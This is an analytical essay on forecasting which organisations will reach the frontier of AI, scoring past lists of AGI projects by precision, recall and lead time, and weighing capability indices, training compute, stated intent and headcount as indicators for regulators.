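# Predicting which organisations will reach the frontier of AI

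## What the frontier is and how a prediction about it can be scored

The frontier of AI is the level of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A frontier developer is an organisation whose best model is at that level, or within a stated distance of it. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, "a handful of companies and research labs" build the most powerful systems in the world. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are at the top of most rankings.

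Governments that want to oversee such developers would benefit from knowing early which organisations to watch, because writing rules, hiring inspectors and negotiating access can take years. Anthropic went from its founding in 2021 to having the best-scoring model in the world in about three years. Researchers have looked for indicators, which are things anyone can measure about an organisation now that might predict whether it will later reach the frontier. Candidates include headcount, publications, computing power, money, test results and a declared aim of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason and act across a wide range of domains, as people can. Testing whether any of these indicators works requires first defining what counts as reaching the frontier and what counts as a good prediction.

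### Where the line falls

Most rankings start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A single benchmark no longer separates the best models once they get nearly everything right, so several groups combine many benchmarks into a capability index, which gives each model one score. The research group Epoch AI publishes one such index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch set its arbitrary scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, scores 150.

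The strictest definition of the frontier is first place on an index of this kind, but there are several indices and they rank models differently. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, it took first place on Epoch's index with 166 points, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). On an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 61, five points below Fable 5.1 and no higher than OpenAI's previous model (Artificial Analysis, *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The mix of tests in each index may explain the difference. Lee reports that Astra set a record on the mathematics benchmarks but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points on software engineering, so which model comes first can depend on which tests an index includes.

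A lab's measured distance from the top is no more stable than which lab is first. On 23 October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Fable 5.1 at 166, the closest Google had come to the frontier since February. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a new version of its index, on which Argon scored 50, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places. The new version also widened the lead of closed models over open-weight ones (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) from 3 points to 12. Because Artificial Analysis had just replaced a good part of the test, the wider gap is weak evidence of a sudden fall in Chinese or open-weight capability.

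A looser definition includes any developer within a set number of months of the leader. Epoch AI calculated that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four months to 14. No Chinese company would have counted as a frontier developer in that period under a three-month cut-off, but the leading one would always have counted under a 14-month cut-off. With a cut-off of around seven months, it would have moved in and out of the category without much change in what it does.

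The remaining option is to ignore test scores and look at the largest training run. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Its main advantage is that a developer can estimate it before the model exists. In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) put OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Google's PaLM 2 at 7 × 10²⁴ and Anthropic's Claude 2 at 4 × 10²⁴. Here too, the cut-off largely determines who counts as being at the frontier. Including every organisation within a factor of three of the largest run admits OpenAI and Google. A factor of five adds Anthropic, and a factor of 100 adds Meta and the Chinese search company Baidu.

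Training compute measures a single run. Analysts usually measure the computing capacity available to an organisation in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. The conversion matters because chips differ so much in capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the roughly 800,000 Google-designed chips the manufacturer Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 came to 2 million H100-equivalents.

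For oversight, a lag in months seems the most sensible of these definitions. First place is too strict, because a company four months behind may soon have what the leader has now, and it deserves attention before then. Compute is only an input, which an organisation can use badly. But measuring a lag requires an index, and every index misses something. Epoch scores a model only if it has results on at least four benchmarks, so a system that a laboratory has not released may have no score. A claim that an organisation "reached the frontier" is therefore incomplete without the index, the cut-off and the date.

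### Who has led since 2012

No capability index covers the 2010s, so this account uses training compute for those years. In data compiled by Cottier and colleagues, Google's own laboratories led for much of the decade, and the compute used in their largest training run grew about ten-million-fold over 11 years. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google's parent company owned but left largely independent, then set the record with AlphaGo, its series of Go-playing systems. OpenAI, founded in 2015, quickly caught up with DeepMind. A partnership with Microsoft from 2019 helped fund OpenAI's later work, and by 2023 OpenAI held the record with GPT-4.

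Scores on Epoch's index go back to December 2021, but Epoch AI warns that estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain. Taken at face value, the scores would make Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia joint leaders for about six weeks in early 2022 with their model Megatron-Turing NLG, whose score could plausibly be anywhere from 94 to 127. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 passed it in March 2022. GPT-4 arrived a year later and led for roughly a year, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted. No model since has led for as long.

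After that, the lead moved often. The table lists each time it changed companies up to the end of 2025, using scores and dates from Epoch AI's published data.

| Lead passes to | With the model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 127.3 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24 May 2024 | 132.3 |
| OpenAI | o1-preview and o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 135.2 and 136.4 |
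| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 April 2025 | 144.0 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 146.8 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 154.0 |

Some of these margins are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by less than a point, but the ranges on those estimates span more than ten points. No single row is therefore strong evidence, though the overall pattern is more reliable. Among individual models rather than companies, the lead changed 17 times after February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which reported Epoch's analysis in mid-2026.

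In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were trading first place, with Google close behind. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top of Epoch's index in October, and by November Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had replaced them. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two newer models on tasks that Epoch's own staff do. Which model led in November depended on the test. On 17 November Fable 5.2 was first in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index with a score of 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*), followed by GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Nine days later GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues,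 *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026).

### Precision, recall and lead time

Suppose that someone publishes a list of organisations expected to reach the frontier, and that some years later the outcome is known. Two fractions describe how well the list did:

- precision = organisations on the list that later reached the frontier ÷ all organisations on the list
- recall = organisations on the list that later reached the frontier ÷ all organisations that reached it

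If the three companies in the table are the ones to find, a list of 50 names that includes OpenAI and Google but misses Anthropic has a precision of 4% and a recall of 67%. A list of only OpenAI and Google has the same recall and a precision of 100%. Neither fraction is enough alone, since a list of every technology company would have perfect recall. The right balance between them depends on what happens to the listed organisations. If they only have to answer a questionnaire once a year, the 48 false alarms do little harm and missing Anthropic is the main failure. If they have to host resident inspectors, low precision quickly becomes a serious burden.

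Precision also depends on when the prediction is scored. If someone named a company in 2020 and it has not reached the frontier by 2026, it counts as a false alarm, but it may still get there in 2030. Precision measured today is therefore a lower bound on its eventual value, as long as the definition of the frontier does not change.

The third quantity is lead time, the interval between an indicator identifying an organisation and that organisation reaching the frontier. Without it, precision and recall can mislead badly. If first place on Epoch's index is used to predict who will take first place on Epoch's index, precision and recall are both 100%, but the lead time is zero and the indicator is useless for planning. Real indicators can fail in the same way, but less visibly. If a company hires thousands of people and attracts enormous investment because its model already leads, headcount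 and investment will correlate strongly with being at the frontier but won't have helped anyone predict who would get there. The median stay at the top is seven weeks, so if a regulator waits for the winner to appear, the lead may change hands before it can respond.

Lead time should run from the day when an outsider could have known the fact. Claude 2 came out in July 2023, and by Cottier and colleagues' estimate its training run was the third-largest up to then. Anthropic first topped Epoch's index in February 2024, more than seven months after Claude 2's release. But the paper with the estimate cites material consulted on 30 October 2023, so a reader who relied on the estimate had at most four months' warning.

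### Why the record is hard to test

The most obvious obstacle to scoring a prediction is that so few organisations have reached the frontier. Between March 2023 and the end of 2025, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google held first place on Epoch's index, and the rankings from autumn 2026 add no others. With three cases, recall can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. Even 100% is weak evidence that a method works, because a method with only a 0.37 chance of identifying each frontier developer would identify all three about 5% of the time (0.37³). This calculation also assumes that the three cases are independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, since many of Anthropic's early staff came from OpenAI.

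A looser definition of the frontier supplies more cases, but each one is arguable. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, scored 147.4 on Epoch's index in July 2025, when the best available model, OpenAI's o3-pro, scored 148.7. Each score is within the other's uncertainty range. xAI never reached the frontier if that requires first place, but it clearly did if a lag of a few months is allowed. Whether a list that named xAI gets credit for a correct prediction could therefore depend on a gap of 1.3 points.

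Another difficulty is that most datasets on AI companies were compiled after the winners were known, and centre on them. Epoch's database of AI companies is probably the best public source on their revenue, funding, staff and computing costs. You, Croxton and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *AI Companies Documentation* that it has "no formal criteria for selection". They gave priority to companies whose models were near the frontier or that mattered most commercially. In September 2025 the database covered seven companies. Epoch AI also says that it had not yet covered Alibaba because it lacked data, although Alibaba's Qwen models had the highest scores of any Chinese developer on Epoch's own index in 2025.

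This is fine for a database meant to describe the leaders, but it makes the database almost useless for testing a prediction. To learn whether heavy funding predicts success, we need data on companies that raised a lot of money and didn't succeed, which a dataset of leaders excludes by design. Without them, we can't calculate precision, because the false positives are missing from the denominator. Epoch's capability index is much better for this purpose because it includes models that never came near the top, such as those from MosaicML, Stability AI and China's 01.AI. It also includes Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which scored 111 in September 2023, about 14 points below GPT-4.

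Hindsight also affects careful academic work. For their comparison of training runs, Cottier and colleagues chose the ten companies with the largest publicly announced runs as of June 2023, which guarantees that every company in the comparison had scaled up. For publications they used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research papers. It listed strangely few from OpenAI, so they added 82 works by hand. That was the right thing to do in 2023, but a forecaster using the same catalogue in 2017 would have had no particular reason to add the missing works, and OpenAI would have appeared to publish very little.

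Finally, mergers and new companies complicate scoring. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind. Cottier and colleagues kept DeepMind separate from the rest of Google in their figures because of its long independence, whereas Epoch's staff counts cover the merged division. A forecaster who had named both laboratories before the merger might claim one hit or two. A list from 2020 could have named OpenAI but not Anthropic, which did not yet exist. xAI has merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, so anyone tracking xAI's staff or spending has to separate them from those of the rocket business.

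These choices affect the results more than they would in a larger sample, so it is best to make them before looking at the outcomes. One reasonable convention is to count a merged organisation once, credit a list that named any of its direct predecessors, and give no credit for a company that departing staff founded later. Under that convention, a 2020 list that named DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI scores two hits and misses Anthropic.

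## Lists of AGI projects from 2017 and 2020, checked against what happened

A real list from 2020 was close to that hypothetical one, but it left out Google Brain and had 70 more names. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank that studies threats to civilisation as a whole, published it as an update to a similar list from 2017. A project usually qualified for either list because the people running it had said they were trying to build AGI. The lists are therefore a rare chance to test stated intent as an indicator, since the compilers chose the names years before anyone knew which organisations would lead.

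### How the compilers searched

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) tried to find every active AGI project in the world and found 45. Most were in universities or companies, and all the larger ones were in the United States or allied countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated the exercise with a wider search and found 72.

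Both searches drew on earlier technical reviews, the field's own journal and conference proceedings, keyword searches of the web and Google Scholar, and what the compilers already knew. The 2020 search also used Crunchbase (a database of start-ups), GitHub (a site where programmers share code) and suggestions from readers of the first survey. Of the 72 projects on the 2020 list, 33 had been on Baum's list and 39 were new. The added sources produced 26 of the new projects (14 from Crunchbase, 11 from GitHub and one from a reader), so the 2017 methods alone would have added 13.

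Fitzgerald and colleagues worked out that 24 of the 39 newly listed projects had already been running in 2017, and they found one more that had been running then but had since stopped. That brings the total for 2017 to at least 70, so Baum's search had found at most 64% of the projects (45 ÷ 70). Six of the projects it missed had no public presence at the time, so no search of public sources would have found them.

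The inclusion rules affect scoring more than the search does. A project counted as active if it had shown any public activity in the previous three years, even if it had since closed. It also had to be working towards AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence. The compilers put 39 other self-described AGI projects that showed little sign of such work in an appendix. Some were GitHub projects that their owners had tagged as AGI, including a program that plays checkers and a library for handling dates and times.

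The most consequential rule excluded projects that did only deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on data) unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues explained that there was too much deep-learning research to examine project by project, and that including it all would have swamped everything else. They also noted that researchers disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI.

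They acknowledged that if AGI could come from deep learning, the field "would look substantially different from the picture painted in this paper". They had searched only in English and only in public sources. Since the 2017 search had missed six projects, they guessed that the 2020 search had missed about six more, and they called their total a lower bound.

The compilers wanted to know what kinds of institution were pursuing AGI, in which countries, with what goals and military ties, and with how much attention to safety. They left the question of which projects could build AGI to future work, so they did not intend the list as a set of predictions. Scoring it as one is still worthwhile, because a regulator with a list like this would be tempted to use it that way.

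### Scoring the 2020 list

One possible outcome to score against is the group of laboratories whose computing power Epoch AI estimated for the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, these are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, the former xAI. The 2020 list has OpenAI and DeepMind. It also has CommAI, a project of Facebook AI Research, which gives Meta (Facebook's present name) a place of sorts. The scores are:

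- recall = 3 ÷ 5 = 60%
- precision = 3 ÷ 72 = 4.2%

Counting CommAI as a hit for Meta is generous, because it was one project inside a much larger laboratory and aimed to develop general-purpose agents to help people with everyday tasks. A reader in 2020 would have learned from the entry that Facebook had some interest in AGI, but not that it would build up one of the world's largest stocks of AI computing power. Without CommAI, recall falls to 40% and precision to 2.8%.

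The outcome is also open to argument, because it measures chips rather than models and the figures are rough. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that Google and Meta divide their chips between their frontier laboratories and other uses, in proportions that outsiders don't know. None of the five is a Chinese company.

The table repeats the calculation for other reasonable outcomes. The second row takes the three top-ranked developers of November 2026. The third adds DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese newcomer, and Alibaba, the top Chinese scorer on Epoch's index in 2025. The fourth adds Baidu and Tencent, two large Chinese companies on the 2020 list. The last counts every organisation within a factor of 100 of the largest training run as of mid-2023, using estimates by Cottier and colleagues.

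| Outcome | Organisations that count | Already existed in 2020 | On the 2020 list | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's five, end of 2025 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI | 3 | 3 | 60% | 4.2% |
| Top three, November 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 2 | 2 | 67% | 2.8% |
| Top three plus two Chinese developers | The above, DeepSeek, Alibaba | 3 | 2 | 40% | 2.8% |
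| Top three plus four Chinese developers | The above, Baidu, Tencent | 5 | 4 | 57% | 5.6% |
| Within a factor of 100 in compute, mid-2023 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Baidu | 4 | 4 | 80% | 5.6% |

Recall ranges from 40% to 80%, although the list is the same in every row, so someone could make the survey look good or bad by choosing a row. Precision barely changes, because the denominator is always 72 and the number of frontier developers is always small.

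The third column shows that the GCRI list did somewhat better than its headline recall suggests, even if the credit for Meta is doubtful. Nobody in 2020 could have listed a company that did not exist, so even a perfect list would have had a recall of only 60% in the first row. The GCRI list reached the maximum possible recall in the first, second and last rows. Of the organisations in the table that already existed, it left out only Alibaba.

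The extra effort in the 2020 search did not improve the score. OpenAI, DeepMind, CommAI, Baidu Research and Tencent AI Lab were all on Baum's list already. Against Epoch AI's five, the 2017 list therefore has the same recall of 60% and a higher precision, 6.7% (3 ÷ 45). None of the 39 projects added in 2020 counts as a hit in any row. Most of them were small, and Baum had already found nearly all the big ones. The additions were useful for describing the field, but anyone using the list as a watch list would have had 39 more names to check.

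The hits also differ in lead time. OpenAI is the clearest success because Baum named it in November 2017, more than four years before GPT-3.5 took first place on Epoch's index in March 2022. DeepMind is a weaker case because it had already set the record for training compute with AlphaGo, so by that measure it was a leader before Baum named it.

Suppose a forecaster in 2020 had simply listed eight large technology companies with AI groups: Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon, Apple, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Against Epoch AI's five, this cruder list has a recall of 40% and a precision of 25% (2 ÷ 8). Against the seven organisations in the fourth row, it has the same recall as the GCRI list with a ninth as many names. Hindsight surely helps in choosing the eight, so these figures overstate how well such a list would have done. Even so, the crude list lacks OpenAI, and the survey added value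 by including it. OpenAI was not a large company, and a forecaster could find it only by looking at what it was trying to do.

### Why Anthropic, Google Brain and Alibaba were absent

Three of the missing organisations, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, did not exist in 2020. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and the other two in 2023. A better search or a better definition of AGI would not have found them. The only remedy is to repeat the survey, and the interval matters a great deal. If GCRI had kept to its three-year interval, the next edition would have come out in late 2023, only a few months before Claude 3 Opus took first place in February 2024. A survey repeated every autumn could have listed Anthropic in 2021, more than two years before Claude 3 Opus. Even a late 2023 edition could have listed xAI more than a year and a half before Grok 4.

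Google Brain is a different kind of miss, because the 2020 survey considered it and excluded it. The survey acknowledged that Google Brain's researchers had worked with DeepMind on AGI, but judged that the laboratory worked mainly on machine learning and was "not sufficiently focused on AGI". Three years later it became part of Google DeepMind. The table's scores don't reflect this mistake, because Google counts as a hit through DeepMind. If each laboratory counted separately, the first row would have six organisations to find and recall would be 50%.

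Uber AI Labs stayed on the list because it had been active within the previous three years, even though Uber had shut it down in 2020. Zoubin Ghahramani, who co-founded the start-up from which Uber built the laboratory, had by then moved to Google Brain. A reader who used the list to decide which organisations to watch would have followed a closed laboratory and overlooked Google Brain.

Fitzgerald and colleagues searched carefully for AGI projects at seven large technology companies (Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter) and found none. They thought this notable given how much money the companies had. At Alibaba they found five laboratories, working on cities, speech, vision, language and decision-making, and classed all of them as narrow AI. At Amazon they found an AI group in the cloud business and a donation of computing resources to OpenAI. Six of the seven rejections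 have held up, in that only Alibaba appears in the table.

Its exclusion looks more arbitrary beside the inclusion of Tencent, whose AI laboratory did not state an interest in AGI on its website either. Tencent made the list because of a 2019 report about a program that had beaten leading players of a popular video game, which Tencent said would help it advance towards AGI. Baidu Research qualified because of a claim from 2018, although the compilers remarked that AGI no longer seemed to be much of a theme there. The three companies probably differed less in what they were building than in what someone had happened to say about it. With so few hits, such differences can change the result. Without Baidu and Tencent, recall in the fourth row would drop from 57% to 29%.

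The rule on deep learning led to the rejections of Google Brain and Alibaba. Every model that has led Epoch's index is a product of deep learning, so the rule required the most explicit declarations from the groups using the method that went on to succeed. It was still defensible. If the compilers had dropped it and added 500 deep-learning groups, including Alibaba's, recall in the third row would have risen from 40% to 60%, but precision would have fallen to about 0.5% (3 ÷ 572). The rule kept the list short but caused one or two serious omissions. The compilers were somewhat lucky that it did not exclude the two best-placed deep-learning laboratories of the time, OpenAI and DeepMind, which both said openly that they wanted to build general AI.

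### What became of the other projects

Many of the listed projects, especially the academic ones, were cognitive architectures. These are computer models of how the parts of a mind, such as memory, perception and decision-making, fit together. Examples include Soar, which began in 1981, and ACT-R, from Carnegie Mellon University. ACT-R's users write small programs that simulate how people do a particular task, then compare the results with human behaviour. Cyc, which began in 1984, took a related approach. Its team set out to write down common sense as a huge collection of formal facts and rules.

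Several of these projects have lasted well as research programmes. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online guide to the field last updated in February 2026, has a short list of representative projects that clearly aim at AGI, remain very active and have published technical details. The list still includes ACT-R and Cyc, along with AERA, an Icelandic architecture designed to learn with little built-in knowledge, AIXI, a mathematical theory of an ideal agent, and HTM, which models part of the brain's cortex. All five were on GCRI's 2020 list, and none has come close to first place on a capability index. A single entry for ChatGPT represents all large language models on Wang's list.

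Wang would object to judging these projects by benchmark scores. The guide distinguishes between reproducing the brain's structure, human behaviour, problem-solving capability, a set of mental functions and general principles of rationality, and warns that the best route to one of these is usually a poor route to the others. An architecture built to explain human memory hasn't failed just because it can't write software. That seems right scientifically, but it matters less for oversight, which is concerned with what a system can do, regardless of the theory behind it.

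The projects have done badly at meeting the dates they gave for AGI. Wang, who leads a listed reasoning system called NARS, suggested in a 2011 interview that it might reach human-level AI by 2021. ORBAI, a small American company, intended to have true AGI by 2025. Astrum, a start-up from 2019, promised to make AGI "a reality within the next decade". By the time of the survey, its founder had taken a job at another company, so Astrum may have had no full-time staff.

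Brain simulations were fewer but much bigger. The Human Brain Project, a consortium of research institutions across Europe, had a commitment of $1 billion over ten years from 2013. Blue Brain, at a Swiss university, was trying to reconstruct a mouse brain digitally in detail. Both were among the four largest projects on the list, alongside OpenAI and DeepMind, so ranking the list by size would have put two neuroscience programmes level with the two future leaders. They were included because the survey used a broad definition of AGI, but neither was trying to produce a general-purpose model of the kind that now leads the rankings.

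Smaller projects often stopped. Of the 45 projects on Baum's 2017 list, 12 (27%) were inactive by 2020. Fitzgerald and colleagues attributed the decline of academic projects mainly to their leaders retiring or moving to other work. One company, Maluuba in Montréal, disappeared because Microsoft bought it and absorbed its staff. Acquisitions like this move people into larger organisations, where they can't be tracked using a list of project names.

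The survey's general conclusions have held up better than its list of names. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no large government AGI projects and inferred that governments would matter mainly as regulators of private companies. They called for urgent attention to how AGI companies are governed and suggested that policymakers might do well to focus on the larger projects. A regulator who followed that advice would have watched four projects instead of 72, and two of the four would have been the right ones. The survey also allowed that a small, underfunded group might get lucky and win, but none of the 72 has done so yet.

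### Stated intent as an indicator, then and now

The 2020 survey allows a rough test of whether stated intent predicts anything that size does not. Six of the listed projects belonged to publicly traded companies: DeepMind, CommAI, Microsoft Research AI, Baidu Research, Tencent AI Lab and Uber AI Labs. The seven companies with no identifiable AGI project are a natural comparison group because they were also large and had AI teams. Two of the six parent companies, Google and Meta, are among Epoch AI's five for the end of 2025, while none of the seven comparison companies is.

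That difference is in the expected direction but too small to rely on. If stated intent made no difference, both successes would have been among the six companies about 19% of the time (15 of the 78 possible pairs). The contrast is stronger if Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent also count as successes, at four of the six against one of the seven, but Baidu and Tencent were listed on thin evidence of intent.

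For projects without resources, a stated intent to build AGI predicted almost nothing about whether they would reach the frontier. Of the 39 listed projects based at least partly in private companies, only OpenAI reached it, and none of the 15 academic projects did. Most people who said they were building AGI in 2020 had no realistic means of doing it.

Combining the two conditions works far better. Eight projects on the 2020 list belonged to a publicly traded company or had at least $1 billion in pledges or investment, according to their entries. These are the six above, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project. Three of the eight are among Epoch AI's five, so keeping only these projects raises precision from 4.2% to 38%, while recall stays at 60%. This filter benefits from hindsight, and someone choosing a cut-off in 2020 might well have picked a worse one. But the improvement is large enough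 that some version of the filter would probably have helped.

Later lists lean further towards organisations with large resources. In October 2024 PitchBook, which sells data on private investment, published a brief on start-ups in what it called AGI research. *AGI Research* (Javaheri, 2024) counted 74 companies, close to the 72 entries on the list from four years earlier, but the kind of organisation listed was very different. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had raised the most money, in that order, and the top ten also included the French start-up Mistral and China's Moonshot AI. The brief treated cognitive architectures as one possible approach for the future, and noted that humanlike thought was hard to model.

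PitchBook's list does better than GCRI's on the same tests. Its published rankings include OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, so recall against Epoch AI's five is 80% and precision is 5.4% (4 ÷ 74). Recall against the top three of November 2026 is 100%. Meta is missing, presumably because the brief was about companies that raise money from investors and Meta funds its own laboratory.

Most of that success came too late to be useful as a forecast, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each already held first place on Epoch's index by October 2024. The exception is xAI, which Javaheri ranked third by money raised, about nine months before Grok 4 came within the margin of error of the best available model. The brief's rankings omit DeepSeek, which became famous a few months after the brief came out, although they include two other Chinese start-ups.

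PitchBook also gave each company a score for its chances of a profitable sale or stock market listing. This score has little to do with reaching the frontier, because a small company can appeal to a buyer without having any chance of training a leading model. OpenAI scored 99, and so did Sanctuary AI, a Canadian maker of humanoid robots on the 2020 GCRI list. Akin, an Australian company also on that list, scored 94 after raising $3.6 million in total. Of the top ten companies by this score, only OpenAI is among Epoch AI's five.

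*China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, was broader. Its "seed list" for China covered brain-inspired AI and brain–computer interfaces as well as mainstream approaches. That breadth makes sense if you aren't sure which method will work, but it brings back the precision problem GCRI had.

By 2025 some writers explicitly considered both stated intent and means. *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* (2025) named five companies that had enough computing power to train a frontier model and were trying to build AGI: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. In the same year AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gave the same five as examples of companies likely to gather most of the computing power. All three leaders of November 2026 are among them, so recall is 100% and precision is 60%. These scores are excellent, but the lists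 gave hardly any lead time, since all three had led before.

In 2020 stated intent was the main criterion for inclusion, and it let in dozens of projects that had no means of getting far. In 2025 computing power was the main criterion, and intent ruled out companies that had the chips but a different business. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their capacity from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave. A list based only on who owns the hardware would therefore include Oracle and omit OpenAI. Asking what each company is trying to build corrects both errors.

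Stated intent is more useful now, but mainly because other indicators have shortened the list before anyone applies it. On its own, it has probably become less informative. Fitzgerald and colleagues already suspected in 2020 that some small companies were using the term AGI to attract attention, and Javaheri described founders with AGI ambitions raising money on the expectation that models would keep improving with scale. When a label attracts investment, more companies will adopt it. If a law attached inspections or reporting duties to the same label, a company could avoid them by describing its work differently, without changing its research.

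## Headcount and the movement of researchers

Headcount is harder to manipulate than a declared aim, because a company has to find and pay every extra employee. It is also clearly connected to the outcome, since people have to build the models. But most published headcounts include many people who don't build models and leave out some who help build them.

### What a staff count includes

Epoch AI tries to count only full-time, permanent employees, which excludes people such as part-time data contractors. It counts all of OpenAI's staff but only the Google DeepMind division of Google, since most Google employees have nothing to do with AI models. This makes OpenAI look relatively larger than it should, because many of its employees do support jobs that Google staffs outside its AI division. The Google count may also be too low, because some employees who work on AI research or products may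 belong to other divisions.

Outsourcing also distorts comparisons of headcount. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found 27 openings at xAI for people to produce or label training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind advertised no such jobs. Other laboratories also use a lot of human labelling but tend to buy it from contractors, so two companies could use the same amount and report quite different headcounts.

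Headcount also misses the work that software now does. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about once a month. If agents substitute for people, a small team with a large agent budget may match a much bigger one.

### The size codes in the 2020 survey

GCRI's 2020 survey allows one early test of size as an indicator. Fitzgerald and colleagues put each of the 72 projects in one of five bands, based roughly on its full-time staff:

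| Size code | Full-time staff, approximately | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 or fewer | 30 |
| Small-medium | 5 to 15 | 23 |
| Medium | 15 to 30 | 13 |
| Medium-large | 30 to 50 | 2 |
| Large | 50 or more | 4 |

The compilers assigned these bands largely by judgement. When a project didn't list its staff, they looked for them on LinkedIn. They also considered funding, publications, part-time staff, outside collaborators and technical achievements, so a project could be in a higher or lower band than it would have been on headcount alone.

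Of the four large projects, OpenAI and DeepMind went on to lead. The other two were the brain simulations. The Human Brain Project finished in 2023 and left neuroscientists a set of shared research tools. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024, and a non-profit institute took over its software and models.

The two medium-large projects were Microsoft Research AI and Vicarious, a San Francisco company that worked on AI for robots. Alphabet bought Vicarious in 2022 for its robotics business. Microsoft still has a large research organisation, but in 2024 it set up a separate division to build its own models, and Microsoft isn't among the leaders as of November 2026.

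Two of the four large projects, OpenAI and DeepMind, were among the top three developers of November 2026. That gives a recall of 67% and a precision of 50%, compared with a precision of 2.8% for the whole list of 72. Adding the two medium-large projects identifies no more of the top three and lowers precision to 33%. Four names picked at random from the list would have had about a 0.2% chance of including both OpenAI and DeepMind (6 of 2,556 possible pairs). Size clearly helped to predict who would lead, but DeepMind was already a leader, so its size partly reflected earlier success.

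The code did much worse on big companies whose AGI work was a sideline. Only six projects ranked above medium, so Facebook's CommAI, Baidu Research and Tencent AI Lab must all have been medium or smaller. Where a laboratory did several kinds of work, the compilers sized only the part aimed at AGI. That was reasonable for a survey of AGI projects, but it left out the people and money that Facebook could later move into the field. Of Epoch AI's five laboratories for the end of 2025, the large projects include only two, a recall of 40%.

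A threshold of 50 employees might have flagged OpenAI more than five years before GPT-3.5 took first place on Epoch AI's index. Epoch records 52 employees for 2016, based on the tax return of OpenAI's non-profit. However, thousands of other technology companies had at least 50 employees that year, so the threshold would have been useless without a list of AGI projects.

### Staff counts against capability rankings

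The best recent figure comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), the filing lists about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024.

The filing also provides a check on outside estimates. Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organisation chart last updated in May 2026, gave around 3,000 employees. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* gave 4,747 for June. If Anthropic grew at a steady rate between the two dates in the filing, it had about 3,700 people in mid-May and 4,000 in mid-June. On that assumption, Palazzolo's figure was nearly a fifth too low and Revelio Labs' about a fifth too high. The two sources differ even more on 2023. Palazzolo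 gives roughly 300 employees for that December, and Revelio Labs gives 617 for the year. Anyone using a headcount threshold would have to specify whose count applies.

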